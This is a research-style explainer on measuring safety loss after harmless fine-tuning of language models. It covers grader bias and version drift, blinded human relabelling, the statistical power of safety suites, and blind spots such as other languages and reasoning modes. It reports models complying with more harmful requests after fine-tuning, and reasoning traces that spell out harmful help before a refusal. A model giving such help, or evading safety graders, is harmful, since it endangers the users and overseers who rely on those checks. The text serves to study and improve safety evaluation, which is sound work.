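In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) checked directly how much of a rise in flagged answers after fine-tuning came from the grader. They trained rank-16 LoRA adapters for Tiny Aya Global, an open multilingual model with 3.35 billion weights, on 1,800 harmless examples, which were the same 600 instructions in English, Korean and Chinese. The test suite had 291 harmful requests in each of those languages and in Swahili, which was not in the fine-tuning data. The models answered with greedy decoding. Qwen3Guard, a model built to label answers for safety, graded the answers, and those it labeled "unsafe" or "controversial" counted as flagged.

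The team trained with three seeds and preregistered (recorded in advance) its predictions for the main tests. It predicted that the flagged rate would rise more in Korean than in English, that a repair method would hold the Korean rate down, and that the model would refuse less often in Swahili. All three predictions held in every seed, but only two of the seeds are a strict test, because the team had already seen the results for the other one when it made the predictions.

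| Language | Flagged on harmful prompts before training | Change, in points (95% interval) | Flagged on harmless prompts before training | Change, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 6.9% | +0.9 (−1.8 to +3.8) | 1.6% | +3.7 (+1.2 to +6.4) |
| Korean | 5.2% | +12.7 (+8.9 to +16.7) | 5.6% | +5.5 (+2.1 to +9.1) |
| Chinese | 8.6% | +4.4 (+1.1 to +7.7) | 4.8% | +7.5 (+4.0 to +11.2) |
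| Swahili | 6.2% | +0.3 (−2.6 to +3.2) | 10.4% | +2.5 (−1.5 to +6.4) |

The Korean rate rose from 5.2% to an average of 17.9% across three seeds (15.5%, 18.9% and 19.2%). The English rate did not detectably change. Removing all Korean examples from the training data made no detectable difference to the Korean rise.

The researchers first checked the grader by labelling 30 answers in each language without seeing its verdicts. In Korean, its verdicts matched theirs on 24 of 30 answers, exactly the 80% minimum they had set. Three other graders matched on only 18 to 22. But this kind of check measures how often a grader is wrong overall, while a before-and-after comparison depends on whether it is wrong equally often for both models.

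Four people then read Korean answers from the original model and one fine-tuned version without knowing which model had written each answer. The first reader was one of the authors, and the other three were native Korean speakers from outside the team.

| Reader | Prompts | Answers the reader marked unsafe, before → after training | Answers the grader flagged on the same prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
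| Author, first set | 94 | 1 → 5 | 2 → 11 |
| Author, second set | 145 | 5 → 11 | 6 → 18 |
| Second reader | 225 | 11 → 28 | 13 → 54 |
| Third reader | 150 | 26 → 52 | 12 → 53 |
| Fourth reader | 150 | 12 → 39 | 12 → 53 |

The author detected no rise in either set, since chance could plausibly explain both differences. The author's counts still moved in the same direction as the grader's, rising by 4.2 points over the 239 prompts, compared with 8.8 for the grader's. The failure to detect a rise looks more like a result of having too few prompts than evidence against a rise, especially as the second reader later agreed with the author on 370 of the 378 answers they both marked.

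The three outside readers each detected a rise. Their samples deliberately included every prompt on which the grader's verdict had changed, so the raw counts exaggerate the rise. After weighting for this, the readers' estimates were 6.0, 10.4 and 9.6 points, compared with 14.1 for the grader. The readers therefore confirmed a loss of safety, but it was about 40% to 75% of the grader's estimate. Nikkumbh and colleagues treat these three readings as exploratory. They arranged them after the author's own reading had found nothing clear, and all three used the seed with the largest Korean rise.

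The third reader marked more than twice as many of the original model's answers unsafe as the fourth did, but their counts rose by almost the same number, 26 and 27, from the original model to the new one. The third reader was stricter about both models, so most of that strictness cancelled out when the two models were compared.

The grader was stricter with the fine-tuned model than with the original, so its strictness did not cancel out when the two were compared. Of the answers the author considered safe, it passed 241 of 245 (98%) from the original model but only 209 of 224 (93%) from the fine-tuned one. This drop is almost the same as in the worked example, and by the formula it would add four to five percentage points to the flagged rate. The grader also flagged a larger share of the answers the author marked unsafe, 17 of 20 after fine-tuning against 5 of 11 before, which pushed the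 score up further, although those counts are too small to say much.

Results on harmless prompts also suggest that the grader judges the two models differently. The grader scored answers to 250 XSTest questions that sound dangerous but are safe. After fine-tuning, the share of Korean answers it flagged rose by 5.5 points. If that whole increase were grader error, and the same error affected the harmful prompts, the Korean increase on harmful prompts would shrink from 12.7 to 7.2 points. In Chinese, flags increased more on harmless prompts than on harmful ones, so grader error might account for all of the apparent safety loss. No blinded reader compared the Chinese answers. The grader's shift does not easily explain why flags on harmful prompts rose so much more in Korean than in English, because flags on harmless prompts rose in English too.

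Subtracting one change from the other is only a rough guide, because a model that refuses less often will answer more of these questions. Some of those answers might deserve to be flagged, but nobody read them to check.

The shift also depended on the training task. When the team fine-tuned the same model to summarise news in one sentence, the flagged rate rose by 4.5 points on harmful Korean prompts and did not change on harmless ones. Checking the grader on one fine-tuned model may therefore not show how it behaves on one trained for a different task.

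A second model, IBM's Granite 4.1 3B, gave a less certain result. The grader's Korean rate rose from 19.2% to 40.3%, but its flags on harmless Korean prompts also rose, from 4.0% to 17.1%. The author marked 83 of 150 answers unsafe before training and 84 after. The second reader's count rose from 9 to 14 on 75 prompts, which could be chance. On about 50 of those prompts, the other two readers found clear rises, from 9 to 20 and from 7 to 15. Nikkumbh and colleagues call the Granite rise likely but not established, whereas a gate that relied on the grader alone would have treated it as obvious.

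This kind of error can also favour one repair method over another. SafeGrad, which adjusts each training step to protect the model's refusals, left the Korean rate 8.4 points lower than ordinary fine-tuning did. Mixing five copies of 47 refusals into the training data lowered it further, to 6.2% for both seeds the team compared. But nobody read the answers from either method, and the mixing may partly have taught the model phrases that the grader counts as refusals.

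### One-letter answers and conflicting measures

Fine-tuning can change a model's style so much that it stops writing sentences. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained two Llama models, with 1 and 8 billion weights, and two Qwen models, with 4 and 8 billion, on five harmless datasets. Three were Alpaca, GSM8K and a set of science questions with written reasoning. The other two required very short answers. ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, expects one letter, and BoolQ, a reading test, expects "true" or "false". Training with four LoRA settings and saving a checkpoint after each of five epochs produced 400 checkpoints in total.

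Some models trained on the short-answer tasks also gave short answers on the safety suite. When asked for a guide to destroying the evidence of a murder, one Llama model trained on BoolQ replied only "FALSE". Llama Guard 3, Meta's grader for harmful content, labelled this reply unsafe. It did the same with many answers from a Qwen checkpoint trained on ARC, most of which were single characters.

The resulting flagged rates are hard to interpret. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's rate was 6.8% before training and 35.8% at its most accurate ARC checkpoint. The smaller Qwen model's rate was 27.0% before training, 48.7% at its most accurate ARC checkpoint and 5.2% at its most accurate BoolQ checkpoint, so training on two short-answer tasks moved the rate about 22 points in opposite directions. Vishnubhotla and colleagues didn't calculate how much of each change came from meaningless answers,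 but they found that less coherent checkpoints generally had higher flagged rates.

They argue that a meaningless answer should count as safe, because the grader is counting a lack of ability as a lack of safety. That is reasonable for a request for instructions, since a single letter helps no one, but less clear for a prejudiced question, where "true" could be a harmful answer. The safe label also shouldn't reassure a developer much, because such a model may still give harmful answers to requests written as multiple-choice questions. Vishnubhotla and colleagues suggest rewriting safety prompts in the format of the fine-tuning task.

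Graders can also disagree when the answers make sense. On the models trained on Alpaca, the SORRY-Bench grader generally found compliance more often than Llama Guard found harmful content. Between the first and fifth epochs of training the smallest Llama model, harmful content became rarer while compliance increased overall.

Both graders could be right, because the model could be answering more requests but giving less dangerous detail. But a developer who chooses the measure after seeing both results can report either an improvement or a regression.

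The 1,840 prompts consisted of 440 from SORRY-Bench, two BeaverTails sets of 700 and 500, and the 200 unsafe prompts in XSTest. After the larger Llama model was trained on GSM8K, Llama Guard flagged its answers much less often than before on SORRY-Bench but more often on the 500-prompt BeaverTails set. The model may really have become safer on one kind of request and less safe on the other, or the grader's errors may have changed differently across topics. Without human labels for the answers, we can't tell from the scores which explanation is right.

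### How much wording affects a grader

If a change in style can mislead a grader, rewording an answer without changing its meaning should sometimes change its label. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) tested this on six open safety graders from Meta, IBM and Google. In one example, a grader gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98, but "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 0.41. Any score below 0.5 counted as unsafe, so the second refusal would have raised the share of answers flagged as unsafe.

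The researchers had a language model reword a large set of answers and check that each new version kept the original meaning. At least one rewording received a different label for fewer than 1% of the answers that a grader had confidently labeled safe, but for 36% to 75% of those it had confidently labeled unsafe, depending on the grader.

Given the first of these results, small differences in wording should add few false flags in a suite where most answers are safe refusals. Larger changes in style are riskier. When the rewordings imitated legal documents, Shakespeare, melodrama or pirates, the larger Llama Guard model changed its label on 6.5% of confidently safe answers, and the larger Granite Guardian did so on 18.9%. Most fine-tuning changes style much less than this, and the test counted an answer if any one of its rewordings changed the label. Even so, a developer who trains a model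 to speak in character or in legal language has good reason to check the grader again.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four safety graders with human labels on 6,642 answers and found that the graders' accuracy varied with the model that wrote the answer. On average, they did only slightly better than chance. These answers were much harder to grade than those in a routine test suite, because people labelled only answers that another grader had already flagged, and many came from deliberate attacks. On some kinds of request, nearly all the graders agreed with one another and disagreed with people, so agreement from a second automatic grader is weak evidence that the first is right.

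More favourable evidence comes from *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), where people marked 136 of 300 answers from three fine-tuned models unsafe and GPT-4o marked 150, a difference of less than five percentage points. But similar totals can hide opposite errors on individual answers. The sample also contained no answers from the models before fine-tuning, so it can't show whether GPT-4o's error changed.

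### When the grader itself changes

A grader can also change between two tests. Many developers use a hosted model as the grader, which its provider may update without notice. In *QuantiBias* (2026), a study of bias in compressed language models, the Gemini grader's labels changed between scoring rounds although the researchers had changed nothing. They found this by having Gemini regrade 150 old answers a day later. Claude, their other grader, gave the same label as before on 95.3% of those answers. The researchers then used a fixed version of Gemini to regrade samples of the affected answers in a single batch.

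Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, found that a newer version of a grader can be stricter or more lenient than the old one. In a preregistered experiment, they had old and new versions of three open models score the same machine-learning research proposals. The newer Qwen was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. The newer Gemma was stricter on a specially constructed set of proposals, but not clearly so on a larger pool. The newer Mistral gave the same score to 93% of the proposals in the larger pool, though it wrote a different explanation for each. These were quality scores, so the sizes of the shifts may not carry over to safety labels, but a developer can't correct for a new version by assuming it is stricter.

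In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, an OpenAI training job failed a safety check that an earlier run on the same data had passed. A changed grader may also explain this case, but nobody on the thread gave the cause.

### Keeping the comparison fair

The simplest protection is to freeze the grader, including its exact version, instructions and sampling settings. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) found that rewording the instructions without changing their meaning altered up to 9.1% of verdicts, beyond the grader's normal variation. A grader with open weights is easier to freeze because the developer can keep a copy.

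If the developer has to change graders, they can use the new one to grade both the reference model's saved answers and the new model's answers. This requires no new answers, but the developer must have kept the full text of the old ones as well as their scores. If the two models' scores come from different graders, the developer can't tell how much of the difference is due to the model and how much to the grader. Zhang and Yang recommend testing a replacement grader on about 200 calls before using it. Their test checks whether the average score shifts, whether the grader ranks the answers differently, and whether most scores collapse onto one value.

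*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes a way to detect silent updates to the grader. The developer keeps a fixed set of answers with human labels and has the current grader score some of them at regular intervals. Because the answers never change, any shift in their scores beyond chance variation must come from the grader. In tests with quality scores, this method detected a switch from one Gemini version to another in all 60 runs and never attributed the change to the product being graded.

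Freezing and regrading deal with changes in the grader, but not with a grader that reacts differently to the two models' answers. In the Korean experiment, the grader stayed the same throughout. *PromptOps* (2026) argues more generally that a fixed automatic grader can lose agreement with people simply because the material it grades has changed.

A developer can check for this second problem by giving both models harmless prompts and grading the answers in the same way. If the new model's answers are flagged more often on these prompts too, the rise on harmful prompts may be partly false. It helps to include ordinary questions as well as ones that only sound dangerous. Both models should answer the ordinary ones, so fewer refusals can't explain a rise in flags. Few answers should be flagged, so people can read them.

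Coherence needs its own measurement, and Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend perplexity, which measures how poorly another language model predicts the text. High perplexity often means that an answer makes little sense. Answer length is even simpler to record, and a sudden increase in one-word answers would have exposed the ARC and BoolQ problem immediately. Length also matters when the test cuts answers off. In Nikkumbh and colleagues' experiment, 34% of the original model's Korean answers reached the 256-token limit, compared with 8% for the fine-tuned version whose answers people read. When the team regenerated the cut-off answers with a higher limit, the average Korean rise barely changed, from 12.7 to 13.2 points.

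The most direct check is to have people read answers from both models without knowing which is which. They can read a random sample, but it is more efficient to read the answers to every prompt where the grader's verdict changed and to a random sample of the rest, because the verdict stays the same on most prompts. In the Korean experiment, the verdict changed on 53 of the 291 prompts. On those 53, the second reader marked 16 more answers unsafe after training than before, and one more on a sample of 172 from the other 238. Scaled up to all 238, that one becomes 1.4, so the estimated rise is 17.4 out of 291, or 6.0 points. Reading only the 53 would have given nearly the same estimate, but nobody could have known that in advance.

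Reading the answers can be quick. One author reported that the second reader needed at most 101 minutes for 640 answers, including some repeats and the Granite sample. Hiding the model's name does not always hide its identity. The first reader, also an author, knew which direction the team expected the result to go and could often guess the model from the length of the answer. Outside readers would not know what the team expected, but they could still guess the model from the length.

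Readers also need a shared rule for borderline answers. Of 100 Granite answers that all four people read, the author marked 57 unsafe and the other three each marked between 20 and 29. With two or more readers, a developer can at least see whether they agree that the model became less safe, even if they disagree about how unsafe it was before fine-tuning.

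## How large must a safety loss be for the suite to detect it?

Even with a fair grader, a score can rise a few points by chance, so a developer needs a rule for which rises to take seriously. The significance level is the false-alarm rate the developer accepts when nothing has really changed, usually 5%. The smallest detectable change is the smallest real rise that the test detects with a chosen probability, called the power, which is usually 80%.

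Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) found in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* that researchers in language technology had largely ignored statistical power. For example, a popular test of whether models can tell if two sentences mean the same thing has 1,725 items, enough to reliably detect improvements of about 1.6 points. But papers claiming a new record on it had beaten their baselines by only 0.6 points on average.

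Safety tests can have the same problem. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on its own answers to mathematics problems. A refusal test seemed to show a 10-point loss of safety, but they count this as a measurement error because the test had too little power to support it. They propose working out how large such a test must be before running it.

### Counting the prompts that changed

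Suppose a grader flags 22 of the reference model's 440 answers and 36 of the new model's 440. If the developer treats these as two independent samples, the rise of 3.2 percentage points is 1.9 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 6% of the time, so the rise is just short of significant at the 5% level.

That comparison ignores the fact that both models answered the same prompts. Suppose 18 prompts turned unsafe after fine-tuning and 4 turned safe. The other 418 got the same label twice, so they don't show which model is less safe. If fine-tuning had no overall effect, each of the 22 prompts whose label changed would be as likely to turn safe as to turn unsafe. McNemar's test calculates how often chance alone would then give a split at least as uneven as 18 against 4, which is 0.4% of the time. The same 880 answers are therefore strong evidence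 of a rise in unsafe answers when the developer compares them prompt by prompt.

A two-sided test at the 5% level also needs at least six prompts to turn unsafe, and more if any turn safe. If five turn unsafe and none turns safe, the probability of a split that uneven in either direction by chance is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6.3%, which is above the 5% threshold. With six, it is 3.1%.

| Prompts that turn safe | Prompts that must turn unsafe | Net rise on 100 prompts | Net rise on 440 prompts |
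|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 points | 1.4 points |
| 1 | 8 | 7 points | 1.6 points |
| 5 | 15 | 10 points | 2.3 points |
| 10 | 23 | 13 points | 3.0 points |
| 20 | 36 | 16 points | 3.6 points |

Noise in the answers changes labels in both directions, which moves a comparison down this table. In the Korean experiment of Nikkumbh and colleagues, the first reader's count of unsafe answers rose from 1 to 5. McNemar's test gave a p-value of 0.22 for this rise, which matches five prompts turning unsafe and one turning safe.

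A developer who cares only about rises can use a one-sided test, which needs five prompts instead of six. The developer has to choose it before seeing the results, because switching to it afterwards doubles the false-alarm rate for rises.

When there are many discordant prompts, a shortcut gives nearly the same answer as the exact test. It counts a change as significant if the net change divided by the square root of the number of discordant prompts exceeds 1.96. The two methods can disagree near this threshold. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared two models on 10,042 common-sense questions, of which 295 favored one model and 249 the other. The shortcut gave a probability of 4.9%, just under the 5% cutoff, and the exact test gave 5.4%, just over it.

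### From a significant result to a reliable test

The table shows what a developer must observe. The real rise must be larger than that if the test is to detect it reliably, because chance pushes about half of all measurements below the true value. If the real rise is exactly 1.96 standard errors, the test misses it half the time. For 80% power, it has to be another 0.84 standard errors higher, or 2.80 in total. This gives:

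**Smallest detectable change ≈ 2.8 × σ_D / √n**

Here n is the number of prompts and σ_D is the standard deviation of the per-prompt difference. That difference is +1 for a prompt that turns unsafe, −1 for one that turns safe and 0 for the rest. If a share u of the prompts turns unsafe and a share s turns safe, the variance σ_D² is u + s − (u − s)².

If fine-tuning turns 4% of responses from safe to unsafe and 1% from unsafe to safe, the variance of the per-prompt change is 0.05 − 0.03² = 0.0491, and its standard deviation, σ_D, is 0.222. On 440 prompts, the smallest detectable change is 2.8 × 0.222 / √440, or about 3.0 points. The actual rise is 3 points, so the suite is just large enough to detect it. If the two models' results were treated as independent samples, with unsafe rates of 5% and 8%, detecting the same rise would take about 1,060 prompts per model.

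The formula relies on an approximation that is less accurate when few labels change. In this example, the exact test has a power of about 77%, slightly below the target. Card and colleagues recommend finding the power by simulation, which avoids the approximation. The developer assumes values for u and s, simulates thousands of suites with those probabilities, runs the planned test on each and counts how often the rise is significant.

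Kotawala checked the formula on real answers from three pairs of models by repeatedly drawing the recommended number of questions. The test detected the difference in 80% to 83% of the draws. With 20% fewer questions, it detected the difference in 69% to 72%.

The total share of labels that change matters as much as the number of prompts:

| Share of labels that change | 100 prompts | 440 prompts | 1,840 prompts |
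|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Not reachable | 1.9 points | 0.9 points |
| 5% | Not reachable | 3.0 points | 1.5 points |
| 10% | 8.5 points | 4.2 points | 2.1 points |
| 20% | 12.1 points | 5.9 points | 2.9 points |

"Not reachable" means that power stays below 80% even if every changed label turns unsafe. In the most favourable case, where no prompt turns safe, the test reaches 80% power when the true increase is large enough to turn about eight of the 440 prompts unsafe on average, a rise of 1.8 points.

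The discordant share is unknown until the new model is tested, but earlier checkpoints from a similar recipe are probably the best guide. If there are none, one can use Wang's rule of thumb. On many benchmarks, the variance of the per-prompt difference was close to p(1 − p), where p is one model's score. At a flagged rate of 5%, the smallest detectable change on 440 prompts would then be 2.9 points, close to the worked example. If the new model changes many refusals in both directions, detecting a change that small would take a larger suite.

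Sample-size calculators can lead a developer to use too few questions. Kotawala gives the example of two models that score 65% and 60%, with a correlation of 0.30 between their results on the same question. The correct number of shared questions is 1,028. Kotawala reports that a textbook formula and two common tools, G\*Power and R's pwr package, give 736 for each model. A user who then multiplies by 1 − 0.30 to allow for the pairing gets 515, about half the correct number. This calculation counts the variance of only one model, but the difference between the scores includes the variance of both. A developer can check any calculator by entering 65% and 60% as independent samples, which should give about 1,470 per model. Kotawala does not claim that published evaluations have made this error.

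Kotawala found that pairing reduced the number of questions needed by a median factor of 2.15 across 40 comparisons of models with 7 to 8 billion weights. Kotawala attributes the unpaired formula to Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), but the sample-size formula in that paper is for paired comparisons. Miller uses it to calculate that an ability test needs about 969 questions to detect a 3-point difference under typical assumptions, and suggests at least 1,000 for new tests.

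### What a small suite does to the rises it finds

A suite with low power misses most small losses and overstates the ones it detects. Suppose fine-tuning changes responses from safe to unsafe on 2% of prompts and from unsafe to safe on 1%, a real rise of 1 point in the unsafe response rate. With 440 prompts, the exact test detects a significant rise only about 15% of the time. A measured rise must be at least 1.4 points to be significant, so every detection overstates the real 1-point loss.

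Lin (2026), in *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?*, shows how unstable small tests can be. Lin compared two ways of choosing video frames on 900 questions about videos, then drew 20,000 random subsets of 200 questions from the same results. In 35.8% of the subsets, the method that scored higher on the full set scored lower. Tests of 200 questions could reliably detect only differences of at least 8.3 to 10.4 points, while papers in that field usually report gains of 1 to 5 points.

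Common safety suites have similar trouble when failures are rare. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated the power of eight suites to distinguish a failure rate of 1% from one of 0.5%. The power was 22.6% for AdvBench, which has 520 prompts, and 59.3% for the largest suite, which has 2,100. These figures treat the two models' results as independent samples, so comparing the models prompt by prompt would increase the power. But even if no responses changed from unsafe to safe, detecting a rise from 0.5% to 1% with 80% power would take about 1,600 prompts.

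### A measured rise of 1.8 points

Real changes after fine-tuning can fall in this difficult range. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, the flagged rate rose from 5.11% before training to 6.93% at the most accurate checkpoint, or about 33 more flagged answers on their 1,840 prompts.

Treated as independent samples, the two rates differ by 1.82 points, with a standard error of 0.78. The rise is 2.3 standard errors, which is significant at the 5% level but below the 2.8 needed for 80% power, so the same suite would often miss a real rise of this size. With 440 prompts of the same mixture, the standard error would be 1.6 points and the rise only 1.1 standard errors, which chance could easily produce.

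A paired analysis could give a much clearer answer, but it needs the discordant counts (how many prompts changed label in each direction), which can't be calculated from the two rates alone. At one extreme, about 33 prompts turned unsafe and none turned safe, and the rise is almost 6 standard errors. At the other, the two models failed on entirely different prompts, so about 220 labels changed, and the rise is still about 2.3 standard errors. The rise exceeds 2.8 standard errors if no more than about 140 labels changed. A developer who saves only the totals from each run can't find out how many did.

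### What several answers per prompt gain

Repeating each prompt reduces the noise in randomly sampled answers. Miller gives the formula for a suite in which each model answers every prompt K times:

**Smallest detectable change ≈ 2.8 × √((ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K) / n)**

The terms σ_A² and σ_B² are the average variance of a single label for each model, and their contribution shrinks as K grows. The term ω² is the variance across prompts of the real change in the chance of an unsafe answer, so collecting more answers per prompt doesn't reduce it.

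The gain fades in the earlier suite with 88 coin-flip prompts, where fine-tuning makes the model answer 22 requests it used to refuse. Each label variance is 0.05, and ω² is 0.0475.

| Answers per prompt | Answers from each model | Smallest detectable change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 440 | 5.1 points |
| 2 | 880 | 4.2 points |
| 4 | 1,760 | 3.6 points |
| 10 | 4,400 | 3.2 points |
| Unlimited | – | 2.9 points |

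Most of the gain from repeating prompts comes from the first few answers. Asking 880 similar prompts once each would also reduce the smallest detectable change to 3.6 points, with half as many answers as asking 440 prompts four times. Adding prompts is therefore a better use of computing time than repeating them, if the developer can write good ones. Repetition is still useful when new prompts are hard to write, or when the developer wants to draw conclusions only about the prompts in the suite. In the latter case, ω² drops out, and ten answers per prompt reduce the smallest detectable change from 4.2 points to 1.3.

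In Miller's example with noisier answers, increasing the number of answers per question from one to ten on a 198-question test reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Even unlimited answers could not reduce it below about 6.6 points.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove this noise, though it may take less computation than repeating the questions, unless the developer wants to study the model at the new temperature. Suppose a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly varies across questions and is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, every chance above one half becomes 1 and every other chance becomes 0. This removes the noise in the answers but triples the variance between questions, which repeating the same questions can't reduce.

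To analyse repeated answers, the developer averages the labels for each prompt, then compares the two averages prompt by prompt. Counting every answer as a separate prompt would make the result look too certain. *Mind the GAP* (2026), a study of the safety of AI agents that use software tools, pooled three runs of each scenario into about 252 results for each model and condition, enough to detect differences of 10 to 13 points. The paper acknowledges that its standard errors are too small because the runs share the same model and scenario. When the researchers kept only one run of each scenario, 13 of the 16 significant differences remained significant, partly because the differences were large.

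### Related prompts

Different prompts can also overlap in what they measure. If ten prompts all ask for help with fraud, a model that becomes willing to help with one may help with the others. Kaur uses a standard correction, the design effect, which is 1 + (m − 1)ρ for groups of m prompts with a correlation of ρ within each group. SORRY-Bench has 440 prompts in groups of ten. If ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so the 440 prompts give about as much information as 232 unrelated ones. The smallest detectable change in the worked example would grow from 3.0 points to about 4.1.

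In a paired comparison, ρ is the correlation between the changes, not between the scores. Kotawala measured it for neighbouring models in the top ten on MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. The median was 0.001, but one pair had a ρ of 0.036. With about 860 questions per subject, that raised the number of questions needed from about 430 to 13,600.

Safety suites may resemble that second pair, because harmless fine-tuning often damages some categories much more than others. The correction matters when the developer wants to draw conclusions about kinds of request that the suite only partly covers. If the developer cares only about the 44 categories, differences between them are part of the result, and the developer can report each category separately, though each has only ten prompts.

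### When the suite finds no failures

A well-trained reference model may give no unsafe answers. If its true failure rate is p and the prompts are independent, the probability of no failures in 440 prompts is (1 − p)⁴⁴⁰. This falls to 5% when p is 0.68%. Any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time, so 0.68% is the upper limit on p at 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of prompts approximates this limit. For no failures on AdvBench's 520 prompts, Kaur gives a limit of 0.57%.

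How useful this limit is depends on what failure rate would worry the developer. A model that failed on 1% of such prompts would have only a 1.2% chance of a clean result, so a clean result is good evidence against a rate that high. But a model that failed on 1 in 10,000 would have a 96% chance of one. Fine-tuning could therefore raise the failure rate tenfold, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, and the model would probably pass every test both before and after. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000 at the same confidence, a developer would need about 30,000 independent prompts without a failure.

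Ten answers to each of 44 prompts do not count as 440 independent trials, for the reasons above. Kaur points to Anthropic's report on Claude 2, which found harmful answers on 4 of 328 prompts, with five answers sampled per prompt. That result can be used to estimate that between 0.3% and 3.1% of prompts would produce a harmful answer in at least one of five samples. It does not give the share of answers that were harmful, which is closer to what users experience.

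The limit also covers only prompts like those in the suite. The calculation treats the 440 prompts as a random sample from a larger set and bounds the failure rate in that set. A model could fail on every request of another kind and still show no failures on the suite. Kaur compared the wording of AdvBench and HarmBench prompts with that of 9,089 real requests to chatbots. Prompts within the benchmarks were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real requests. Those requests came mostly from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

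If a service received a million requests, all like the suite's, a failure rate of 0.68% would mean about 6,800 unsafe answers. Most services receive far fewer requests of that kind. If only one in a thousand of the million requests resembled the suite's prompts, the 0.68% limit would allow about seven unsafe answers to those 1,000 requests and would not apply to the other 999,000.

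## Which safety losses lie outside what the suite tests?

Adding prompts of the same kind makes a suite's score more precise, but it can't reveal a change in behaviour that none of the prompts elicits. Suppose a fifth of the harmful requests a service receives are in Portuguese and the rest are in English. Fine-tuning leaves the rate of unsafe answers at 5% in English but raises it from 5% to 20% in Portuguese, so the rate across all harmful requests rises from 5% to 8%. A suite of 440 English prompts would show no change on average. A suite of 44,000 English prompts wouldn't either, and its narrower error bar would make the wrong conclusion look more certain. If 88 of the 440 prompts were in Portuguese, the suite would record about 13 more unsafe answers after fine-tuning.

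In general, if fine-tuning changes the unsafe rate by dₖ for requests of kind k, and these make up a share vₖ of the suite and a share wₖ of real requests, then:

**Average change in the suite's score = Σ vₖdₖ**

**Change in real use = Σ wₖdₖ**

A larger suite reduces the random error around the first sum. It still can't detect changes in the model's behaviour on kinds of request where vₖ is zero, because those requests don't contribute to the score.

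### Languages other than English

Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, measured how well English results predict results in other languages. They generated 1,000 harmless instructions and answers, starting from Dolly, and translated them into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog. They then fine-tuned six small models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families on each of the nine versions, with three training seeds. Each fine-tuned model responded to SORRY-Bench's 440 unsafe requests in English and in the language of its training data. Native speakers had corrected the translated requests, and a translation model translated the responses into English for the grader.

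Fine-tuning Gemma-3-4B in English hardly changed how often it complied with harmful English requests, and fine-tuning it in other languages generally made it comply with fewer of them. But the models fine-tuned in other languages complied with harmful requests far more often when tested in the language of their training data. The version trained on Portuguese complied with four times as many harmful Portuguese requests as the original model did, an increase that English-only tests would have missed.

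The smaller models changed in less predictable ways:

| Model | Fine-tuning language | Compliance in English, before → after | Compliance in the fine-tuning language, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | Portuguese | 30.2% → 72.0% | 17.7% → 60.3% |
| Gemma-3-1B | Hindi | 30.2% → 76.8% | 16.6% → 42.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Portuguese | 34.5% → 49.5% | 13.2% → 25.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Hindi | 34.5% → 50.5% | 23.0% → 13.7% |
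| Qwen3-0.6B | Portuguese | 83.2% → 72.5% | 65.7% → 43.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Hindi | 83.2% → 36.5% | 42.3% → 4.8% |

The English suite would have caught the damage to both Gemma versions. The Llama model trained on Hindi rose 16 points on an English test but fell 9 points on a Hindi test, so testing only in the language of the training data can also mislead. The Qwen model's lower rates probably reflect general damage, because it also answered fewer harmless requests.

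These figures come from an unusually strong LoRA setting. With a weaker one, the Llama model's Hindi rate rose slightly, from 23.0% to 25.3%, while its English rate still rose by 8.5 points. Translation also adds some error, since reviewers judged 94% of the translations from Portuguese accurate but only 74% of those from Irish and Tagalog. The grader may also have inflated some of the rises, as it did in Nikkumbh and colleagues' Korean experiment.

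### Thinking modes and reworded requests

Some models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and users can turn this on or off. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) gave harmful requests to four sizes of Qwen3 with reasoning on and off, without changing each model's weights.

| Model size | Unsafe final answers, reasoning off | Unsafe final answers, reasoning on |
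|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 47.1% | 52.8% |
| 1.7 billion | 31.7% | 40.8% |
| 4 billion | 16.4% | 18.9% |
| 8 billion | 18.3% | 20.0% |

The rise for the largest model could be due to chance. When the researchers also counted harmful help in the visible reasoning, the rises were larger, ranging from 5.2 to 13.4 points, and were clear at every model size. A grader that reads only the final answer would miss cases where the model works out the harmful instructions in its reasoning and then refuses.

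These models' weights didn't change, so the rises are not safety regressions. But a suite run in one mode doesn't measure safety in the other. This experiment can't show whether fine-tuning damages the two modes by different amounts.

Latif and colleagues also tested OLMo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from several stages of training. The chat version scored 3.0% on SORRY-Bench after supervised fine-tuning and 3.9% at the end of training, a rise of about four prompts in 440. On AILuminate, another collection of harmful requests, the chat version's rate doubled from 4.8% to 9.8%. Over the same stages, the reasoning version's rate fell from 8.9% to 7.6% on SORRY-Bench while rising from 13.8% to 15.3% on AILuminate.

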